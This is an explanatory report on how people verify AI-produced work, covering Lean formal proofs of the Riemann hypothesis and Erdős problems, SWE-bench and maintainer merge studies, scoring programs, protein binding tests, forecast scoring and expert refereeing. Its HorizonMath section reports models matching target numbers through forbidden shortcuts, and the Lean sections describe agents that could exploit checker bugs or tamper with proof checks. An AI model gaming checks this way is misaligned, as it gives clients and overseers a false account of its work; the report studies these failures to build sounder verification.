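Most mathematical claims are about infinitely many cases, so no single object can certify them. They need a proof, but experts can miss an error in a long one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer checks the proof, which is written in a language such as Lean.

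The first part of a formal proof is the statement. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of the zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2. In ordinary notation, the Lean version reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every n = 0, 1, 2, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

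The clause about −2(n + 1) excludes the zeros at the negative even numbers, and without it the statement would be false. The clause s ≠ 1 excludes the point 1, where ζ is undefined. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its library assigns ζ a value there.

The definitions that the statement relies on also have to be right. If a file defined ζ(s) as 1 for every s, the function would have no zeros and the hypothesis would be trivially true. The real definition is in Mathlib, a large library that Lean's users maintain together.

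Lean turns the proof, however its author produced it, into elementary steps and passes them to the kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows by the rules of logic. Readers need to trust only the kernel, not the author or the rest of the software.

Finally, Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which are statements accepted without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. The list shows if someone has cheated by declaring the desired theorem as an axiom and then "proving" it in one line. It also shows if a proof is unfinished, because the placeholder for a missing step counts as an extra axiom.

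### How people checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. The certification follows four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post from a week earlier on how to interpret such claims.

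| Criterion | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and no other | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement |
| The proof is valid | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

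*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a journal article, described the statement 16 months before the proof. Alpöge therefore could not have shaped the criterion to fit what Claude could prove.

Sutherland (2026) describes one set of checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel, nanoda, accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Lean's own kernel was still running that evening but had accepted the proof by the time the communities issued their statement the next day.

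Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the company behind the proof. That connection would seriously weaken a review, which depends on the reviewer's judgement, but these verdicts came from separate checking programs. Sutherland also published the exported proof so that anyone with about 50 GB of memory could repeat the fastest check.

The checkers could also contain errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in bugs in the Lean kernel and other checkers in 2026, many of them found with the help of AI models. An agent might in principle exploit such a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner has seen no agent try this without explicit instructions, but the possibility is one reason to use several independent kernels, since a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each.

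Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. *Automation and Validation* sensibly points out that someone is far more likely to prove the wrong statement than to get the theorem prover to accept a false proof.

That risk was higher for another part of the release. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's code proves similar claims about the larger family of Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release supplied its own statements of these claims, whereas Mathlib already contained the statement about ζ. In two of the supplied statements, a single strict inequality excludes genuine zeros that the claim is not supposed to cover. Writing "greater than or equal to" there would have made the statements false. People had to read these lines closely, but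 there were only about twenty, rather than 17 million.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The Riemann hypothesis was one success, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other problems Claude failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* was designed to record failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures in advance from 652 open problems. He and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI gave each of five AI models one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

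A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the problems, and the other four models resolved none. One is about networks of points and lines, in which joined points must have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part came very close to needing only two. The model disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if the finite parts come close enough to needing only two. The attempt took 15 hours and cost $218.

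In further attempts with larger budgets, the same model resolved three more conjectures, including one that Erdős first posed in 1931. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom exclude these results from the benchmark score because the further attempts did not follow the same rules. In the main run, they also excluded a disproof of the 1931 conjecture because its $405 cost exceeded the limit.

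The two researchers accept a proof only if it passes Comparator, a program designed to check proofs from submitters who may be trying to cheat. The agent and Comparator run in separate sealed environments, so the agent can't tamper with the check. The theorem and every definition behind it must exactly match a trusted copy, which prevents the agent from proving something easier or changing what a term means. Comparator also rejects any proof that uses an axiom beyond the standard three, and it rechecks the whole proof in the kernel instead of relying on the agent's own run.

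This strictness matters because good solutions were rare. Suppose all 68 attempts had produced plausible proofs in English, but only two were sound. A reviewer who accepts 90% of sound proofs and 30% of unsound ones would have passed about two sound proofs and 20 unsound ones. With Comparator, the other 66 attempts reached their spending limits without a verified proof.

The strict standard that keeps false accepts rare also causes more false rejects. A model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Mathlib lacks. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a more famous open problem, though mathematicians would often consider that a definitive answer. A client who wanted to learn as much as possible about the 68 problems might find some of the rejected work valuable.

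### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel can determine that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the client had in mind. A small slip in translation can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, one of the 68 open problems, claims that for every whole number n above 2 there are three different positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

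4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

Suppose a translator forgets to specify that these are fractions. When Lean divides one natural number by another, it rounds the result down, so 4/5, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 are all 0. For any n from 5 upwards, x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4 then solve the equation, because both sides are 0. For n = 3 or 4, x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3 solve it, because both sides are 1. The mistranslated conjecture therefore has a proof of a few lines, which the kernel would accept. Testing a small case such as n = 5 can reveal the mistake, because Lean would confirm that 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, although the fractions on the right add up to 13/12.

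That example is invented, but similar trouble has occurred with real problems, often because the original wording was ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent attempted 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős's problems. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of those problems.

The answer to Problem 741, one of the other three, depends on the meaning of "density". Density is the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. As one counts higher, this share may settle at a single value or keep rising and falling. The agent disproved the claim for sets whose share settles, and proved it for the upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning. The question is still open for the lower density. Both proofs were valid, and Lean accepted them, but a client who saw only one could have got the wrong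 answer to the intended question.

Problem 728 shows how people can catch such a mismatch. The problem is to find how much larger a + b can be than n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. Without further restrictions, there is an easy solution with n = 1, a = m and b = m + 1 for any positive whole number m, because (2m)! / (m! (m + 1)!) is always a whole number. With m = 3, for example, 3! × 4! = 144 divides 6! = 720. The gap between a + b and n is then 2m, which can be as large as one likes, so this version is surely not what Erdős had in mind.

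Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts what happened next. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof produced by two AI systems, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle. Members of the forum on Bloom's website pointed out that the problem's wording was vague, and agreed to count the proof as a partial result because it settled only one reading. They didn't need to find a mistake in the Lean code to decide this. They also identified the version they believed was the real problem. Barreto gave it to the same systems, and they had a proof two days after the first announcement.

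Formal code sometimes covers less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, many of them with Lean files. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's count that in about 38 of 290 cases the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came "with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did. Finding the difference requires comparing the theorem stated in the code with the one in the paper.

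People can disagree about what a proof shows even when its formal statement is exact. Liu records a dispute over whether the Lean statement of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result matches the informal claim. For the 68 Erdős conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 statements from an existing public library and had an AI system translate the other 18. Bloom then read each of the 18 to confirm that it represented the original problem. So even this benchmark depends on review, but one expert could do it in advance, and it doesn't need to be repeated for later attempts.

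### A valid proof of a known result

A client who asks for a new theorem also needs to know that nobody has proved it before, and a proof assistant's kernel cannot check that. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, treats the validity of a proof, the accuracy of its statement and its novelty as separate questions, each needing its own evidence.

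Erdős Problem 397 is an example. According to Liu, it was one of several Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026, with Aristotle translating the proofs into Lean. It later emerged that the same problem had appeared in 2012 in the test that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants were expected to solve it in a few hours. The proof was still correct, so it was just as useful to a client who only wanted to know whether the claim was true. But it was not evidence that AI could solve problems beyond the reach of mathematicians.

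KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI seemed to have solved, searched the literature for a solution to Problem 728 and found none. Within days of the proof, however, the mathematician Carl Pomerance showed that he could modify his own earlier argument to get a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof. The theorem appears to have been new, but an expert could have derived it fairly directly from published work.

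## Tests, measurements and real-world results

Few outputs come with a proof that covers every case. A client can still run a program on some inputs, make a protein and see whether it binds to its target, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. These checks cover only some cases or measure only one property, so bad work can sometimes pass.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
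|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A program, chosen inputs and the expected results | The program gives those results on those inputs | Other inputs, and code that is hard to maintain |
| Inspection of the final state | The files or records an agent leaves behind, and a description of what they should be | The inspected parts are as required | Harm elsewhere, and how the agent got there |
| Scoring program | A mathematical object or formula, and a rule for scoring it | It meets the rule or beats the best known score | Whether a better one exists, or whether a close match is exact |
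| Laboratory experiment | A physical sample and a way of measuring it | The sample had the measured property in those conditions | Every property that nobody measured |
| Resolved forecasts | Stated probabilities and the later events | Over many forecasts, the probabilities were well judged | The reasoning behind them |

### What a unit test samples

A unit test runs a piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an agent writes a function to recognise leap years, and the function returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4. It passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024. It gives the wrong answer for 1900, which was not a leap year, but the client won't find out unless somebody tests a century year that isn't divisible by 400.

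A tester can estimate a program's failure rate by running it on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 random tests, so 300 passes are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Programmers usually choose inputs by hand, because mistakes cluster in rare cases like century years. This finds more bugs but doesn't give an estimate of the failure rate.

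SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark that uses unit tests to grade coding agents. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a human developer has already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the change resolves the issue. The others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to confirm that the change hasn't broken the features they cover. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

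### What maintainers thought of the changes that passed

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official code. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge changes that pass the benchmark's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as usual, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a change. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

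METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing changes covering 27 issues, and they found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. METR did not pick these changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Still, correcting for the observed rate made little difference to the results.

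The maintainers' own verdicts were less consistent. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Many of the rejections were probably close calls, because the maintainers rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. An agent as good as the human developers could therefore expect a 68% acceptance rate, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a merge rate of 34%, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%.

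Merge rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below (standard error 2.7) after it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR's summary, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed.

The adjustment is rough. With only 47 human changes, the maintainers' true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error leave this out. Dividing by 0.68 also allows for false rejects but not for false accepts. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, so the adjustment implies that 57% of these were good. If they also accepted one bad change in ten, the share of good ones, p,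 would have to satisfy

0.68p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.39

which gives p = 50%.

METR sorted the maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes into three main groups: the change did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions). The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to resolve the issue. Claude Opus 4 had fewer changes that failed the tests and more that fell short only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

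The maintainers' strictness over details doesn't explain the whole gap, though a client who needs a script for one afternoon might not care about a project's conventions. The results were similar when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainers judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR does not conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might prevent many of the faults. The study covers one benchmark and one agent setup, and its newest model is now more than a year old. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but METR treats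 this as weak evidence, partly because the trend is no longer statistically significant when only the best models of their time are included.

METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, had found a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but when METR staff reviewed 15 of the model's changes, none was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average.

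### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI's February 2026 audit found a far higher rate of faults than METR's one issue in 27. It covered 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. In one of these tasks, the original developer fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent covers only one.

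The two studies can both be right. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests, and 82 problems are 16% of the whole benchmark. METR looked at a mixed group of failed changes, many of which were wrong.

If all the other problems are sound, an agent that solved every one of them but none of the 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement. Some models had also memorized answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every model OpenAI probed, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

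### Writing down what a maintainer wants

One response to METR's findings is to have maintainers state their standards in advance. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this for a benchmark described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing criteria that a change must meet before they would merge it. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing one is grounds for refusing the change, while others only affect its score.

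Where possible, programs apply the criteria by running tests, checking that the agent edited only the files it needed to, and running the agent's own tests on the old code. The agent's tests should fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code can't detect the bug. A language model judges qualities such as readability. It also adapts the benchmark's tests to the names the agent chose, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem.

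In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The result looks the same on screen, but if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. Tests of the program's current output would not catch this problem, which the maintainer had made a blocker.

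Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all earns the weighted share of criteria it meets, so these scores are not merge rates. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes must have cleared every blocker.

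No maintainer reads the individual changes. Fixed criteria avoid some of the inconsistency that METR found, but they also make one maintainer's preferences binding, even where a colleague would have accepted the change. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy, but they describe it in one place as fewer false accepts than a rival benchmark and in another as fewer false accepts and false rejects. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily check either claim. Epoch AI labels that edition "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

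Cognition's audits also found faults in human work. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers often found edge cases that the merged code had missed. METR's maintainers may therefore have been right to reject some of the human changes.

### Inspecting the final state

When an agent's job is to change something, a program can check the result instead of relying on the agent's report. Suppose a shop asks an agent to cancel an order and refund the customer £40. The program checks the shop's database to confirm that the order is cancelled, that there is a single new refund of £40, and that nothing else has changed. Without that last check, an agent that cancelled all the customer's orders could pass.

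A check of the database won't show whether the agent sent the customer a rude email or copied their address into a public file. The check can also fail good work if there was more than one acceptable result, for example if the customer had asked for store credit instead.

Cognition quotes a more technical example from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and save it in a particular folder. A hidden program loads this version and checks its answers against the original's. It then times both versions on random networks of 300 points. To pass, the agent's version must be at least 5,000 times faster, measured by the geometric mean of the speed-ups.

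A geometric mean can hide a weak result. If the new version is 50,000 times faster on one pair of networks and 500 times faster on another, the mean speed-up is √(50,000 × 500) = 5,000. The new version therefore passes, even though it is ten times slower than the target on the second pair. Passing also doesn't show how it performs on networks of 30,000 points.

### Scoring programs

For some mathematical problems, a program can measure how good a solution is without knowing the best one. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. One problem is to fill a table with seven rows of six whole numbers, keeping the largest number as small as possible. Each row must start at 0 and increase, and no difference between two numbers in the same row may occur twice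 anywhere in the table.

A smaller version has the rows 0, 1, 6 and 0, 3, 7. The differences are 1, 5 and 6 in the first row and 3, 4 and 7 in the second, so none repeats, and the largest number is 7. The largest number in the best published table for the full problem is 112, and a program can quickly check whether a new table is valid and whether its largest number is below 112.

The program can't determine whether the new table is the best possible. The seven rows contain 105 differences, so the largest number must be at least 105, but a table whose largest number is 111 doesn't show whether 110 is possible. The "best published" label is also reliable only if the benchmark accounts for every earlier result.

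Other problems ask for an exact formula, whose value must match a reference number to 20 digits (or fewer if the reference is less precise). GPT-5.4 Pro found a formula for an integral from physics whose value is about 1.77425:

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the reference to 140 digits.

Agreement on that scale is strong evidence but not proof. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 to more than 25 digits but is not a whole number. Wang and colleagues therefore treat numerical matches as strong conjectures until somebody proves them. They also give a derivation for the integral.

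Scoring programs can also compare an agent's work with that of human researchers. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators deleted the code for the main contribution of each of 48 computer science papers and gave agents five hours to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote better code for 28 of them. The comparison uses each paper's own workloads, so the new code may not be better on other data.

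### Passing without doing the task

HorizonMath also measures how often agents pass a test without doing what the task asks. Its AI judge flags formulas that match the reference number but use forbidden operations. The table compares these flagged answers with the problems each model solved properly.

| Model | Matched the number but broke the rules | Solved properly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 50 | 10 |
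| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 16 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 | 3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 1 |

Without the rules check, these models would have appeared to solve 190 problems between them instead of 43, because about 77% of the apparent successes broke the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex broke them on 44% of all 113 problems, and Kimi K2.6 broke them on 4%.

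These figures are not a ranking of the models by honesty. Wang and colleagues note that the GPT models attempted more problems, which gave them more chances to break the rules. The setup also matters, as GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules about three times as often in Codex as in the Max setting. The AI judge can also miss violations or flag work that broke no rules. Most of these problems have no known solution, which may make forbidden shortcuts more common than in ordinary work.

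Rates for software are harder to find. In METR's 2025 study, one of the four reviewed changes that passed the tests did not correctly implement the main function, but four changes are too few to give a reliable rate. Such a fault also does not show that an agent was gaming the tests, since the agent may have made a mistake that the tests did not cover.

### What a laboratory test leaves open

Proteins that bind to a chosen target can block or activate it, which makes them useful starting points for drugs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that some of its models' designs bind to their targets. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that GPT-6.2 used reasoning and general-purpose code to design very small proteins for five human targets. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322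 of them, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

The results varied widely by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 successful designs for one target, IL-17A, but only one for another, TrkA. Specialised structure-prediction tools helped select the candidates, so the 10.9% applies to a filtered set and does not measure what GPT-6.2 could do alone.

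A persuasive explanation can't affect the result of a physical test. The test still makes errors, though, and these matter more when few designs work. Suppose 10% of designs truly bind, and a test detects 95% of those but also gives a positive result for 2% of the others. By the formula for accepted outputs, 84% of the positives would be real. If the laboratory required positives from two tests, the figure would rise to 99.6%, provided the errors were independent. But a protein that sticks to the measuring equipment may give a false positive both times.

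Good laboratory practice can reduce such errors. Anthropic had Claude models design proteins for 16 targets using specialised design software. Two outside organisations made every design exactly as delivered, and 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) bound their targets. Adaptyv Bio, which ran tests for the project, did not know which Claude model had designed each protein. It measured binding twice at each of five concentrations. The higher success rate does not show that Claude is the better designer, because the targets and tools differed.

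A protein that binds its target may also bind to many other molecules, fall apart in the body or attach at a spot where it has no effect. One of OpenAI's targets was PD-L1, which some tumours use to signal immune cells called T cells to switch off. A useful drug would have to block that signal, and a binding test can't show whether a design does.

Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that Biohub's designed proteins were stable and bound tightly and specifically, and that those for PD-L1 restored signalling in T cells in the laboratory. Clinical trials would have to establish whether any of these proteins is safe and effective in patients.

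### Scoring forecasts

The client who commissioned a five-year comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet could also ask the agent for predictions whose outcomes will be known sooner, such as the chance that Alphabet's revenue grows faster than Microsoft's next year. If the agent estimates 70%, the outcome can't show whether that estimate was right, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. But a scoring rule can reward good probabilities over many predictions.

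The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a probability of 0.7 that Alphabet grows faster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose 70% is the agent's real estimate. Its expected score for stating that figure is

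0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Suppose a forecast is scored by its squared error, so lower is better, and the forecaster's real estimate is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25. Reporting r when the real estimate is q adds (r − q)² to the expected score, so reporting the real estimate always gives the best expected result. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

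Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose the score were the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, instead of the squared difference, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would have an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if they reported 70%. Reporting 100% would reduce it to 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

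It takes many forecasts to separate skill from luck. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every question. An agent that correctly gives 70% chances has an expected score of 0.21, which is only 0.04 better. Its score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so after 84 independent questions the standard error of its average is 0.02, still half the expected lead.

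Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions, since an agent can score very well by predicting near-certainties. A good record on one-year forecasts is also limited evidence that an agent can forecast accurately five years ahead.

The client and the agent should agree on the dates and the source of the figures before the forecast. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Alphabet's in December, so "next year" could mean two different periods, and the answer might depend on which figures the client compares.

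## Review by human experts and how far they agree

When no proof, test or later event can settle whether an output is good, a client can ask experts to read it. The verdict depends on who the experts are, what standard they apply and what happens when they disagree. Mathematics is a good field in which to study expert review, because a proof written in ordinary prose is supposed to be either sound or not, yet often only a few specialists can tell.

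### Why informal discussion was not enough

In First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, AI systems attempt problems that people have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released the first ten problems in February 2026, and the organisers kept their answers encrypted for about a week. Anyone could take part. The organisers did not run the AI systems or grade their attempts, and left mathematicians to discuss the results on a message board.

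Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the organisers' own tests of AI models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI posted solutions that its models had produced with "expert feedback" from mathematicians, and its chief scientist thought six were likely to be right. By the end of the day, mathematicians had pointed to a possible gap in at least one of those six. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and sometimes couldn't tell how much of the work people had done. Nobody had been assigned to read any particular solution to the end or had defined what counted as a correct one.

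The lack of a standard caused trouble even for a team that recruited experts. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia offered solutions to six problems, and that the experts consulted were unanimous about five. For Problem 8, three outside specialists in the relevant branch of geometry judged the solution correct before the deadline. A mathematician inside Google then expressed reservations, so the team collected more opinions. Five of seven experts accepted the proof and two considered it incomplete.

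None of the seven experts reported an error, but most thought parts of two steps were sketchy. They disagreed about whether the proof was "publishable after minor revisions", which was how Feng and colleagues had interpreted "correct".

The episode also shows how little a small unanimous panel can prove. If a client picked three of those seven experts at random, all three would accept the proof with probability

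(5/7) × (4/6) × (3/5) = 2/7 ≈ 29%

and the client would never learn that the proof was controversial.

### The procedure for the second batch

The organisers ran the second batch in June 2026 much more like a journal. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes it as the first test to combine research-level problems, answers absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

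Contributors supplied ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and one expert checked each human proof. The organisers then ran four AI systems on the problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses (programs that call AI models many times and have them check each other's work) from academic teams. A technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

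The organisers asked the contributors to suggest specialists as referees, and confirmed three for each problem. Two or three of them read each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. Close expertise helps referees judge a problem's difficulty as well as catch errors. One referee for Problem 1 said that someone who knew certain earlier papers well could solve it in a few hours, although it had taken the contributors several days. But the people who know a narrow subject best often have a stake in it. A referee for Problem 2 complained that a solution cited two older papers but not the referee's own, which made the referee easy to identify despite being anonymous.

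The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which was which. This kept referees from favouring a famous company or a friend's project, but it could not hide that an AI had written every solution. The pool contained no human proofs, so nobody knows how often these referees would have failed a good human proof. METR's study of software changes did include a human baseline, in which maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes that had already been merged.

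There were four grades, and the first two counted as passes:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreement is about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but repairing a flaw would take significant effort.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to tell the grades apart. The editors told them to imagine a specialist fixing any error or gap in the proof. If the referee was confident enough in the fix that nobody would need to review it, the proof needed minor revisions. Otherwise, it needed major revisions. The editors also told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

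The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask each other mathematical questions only for clarification, and each judged independently. The editors then read the reports, settled on one verdict for each solution and published their reasons.

Projects settle disagreements between experts in different ways. Feng and colleagues went by the majority. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a set of university-level proofs, two experts grade each solution where possible, and a third decides if they disagree. The choice of rule can change the result. Aletheia counts as having solved Problem 8 under a majority rule, but the same seven opinions would leave the matter undecided if the rule required unanimity.

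The review took 30 experts two days, or 60 person-days in total, which is about a day and a half for each solution. Even so, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes the meeting as an accelerated version of a process that usually takes half a year or more.

### Where the referees disagreed

The editors passed 17 of the 39 solutions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The table gives the number of solutions with each final grade.

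| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
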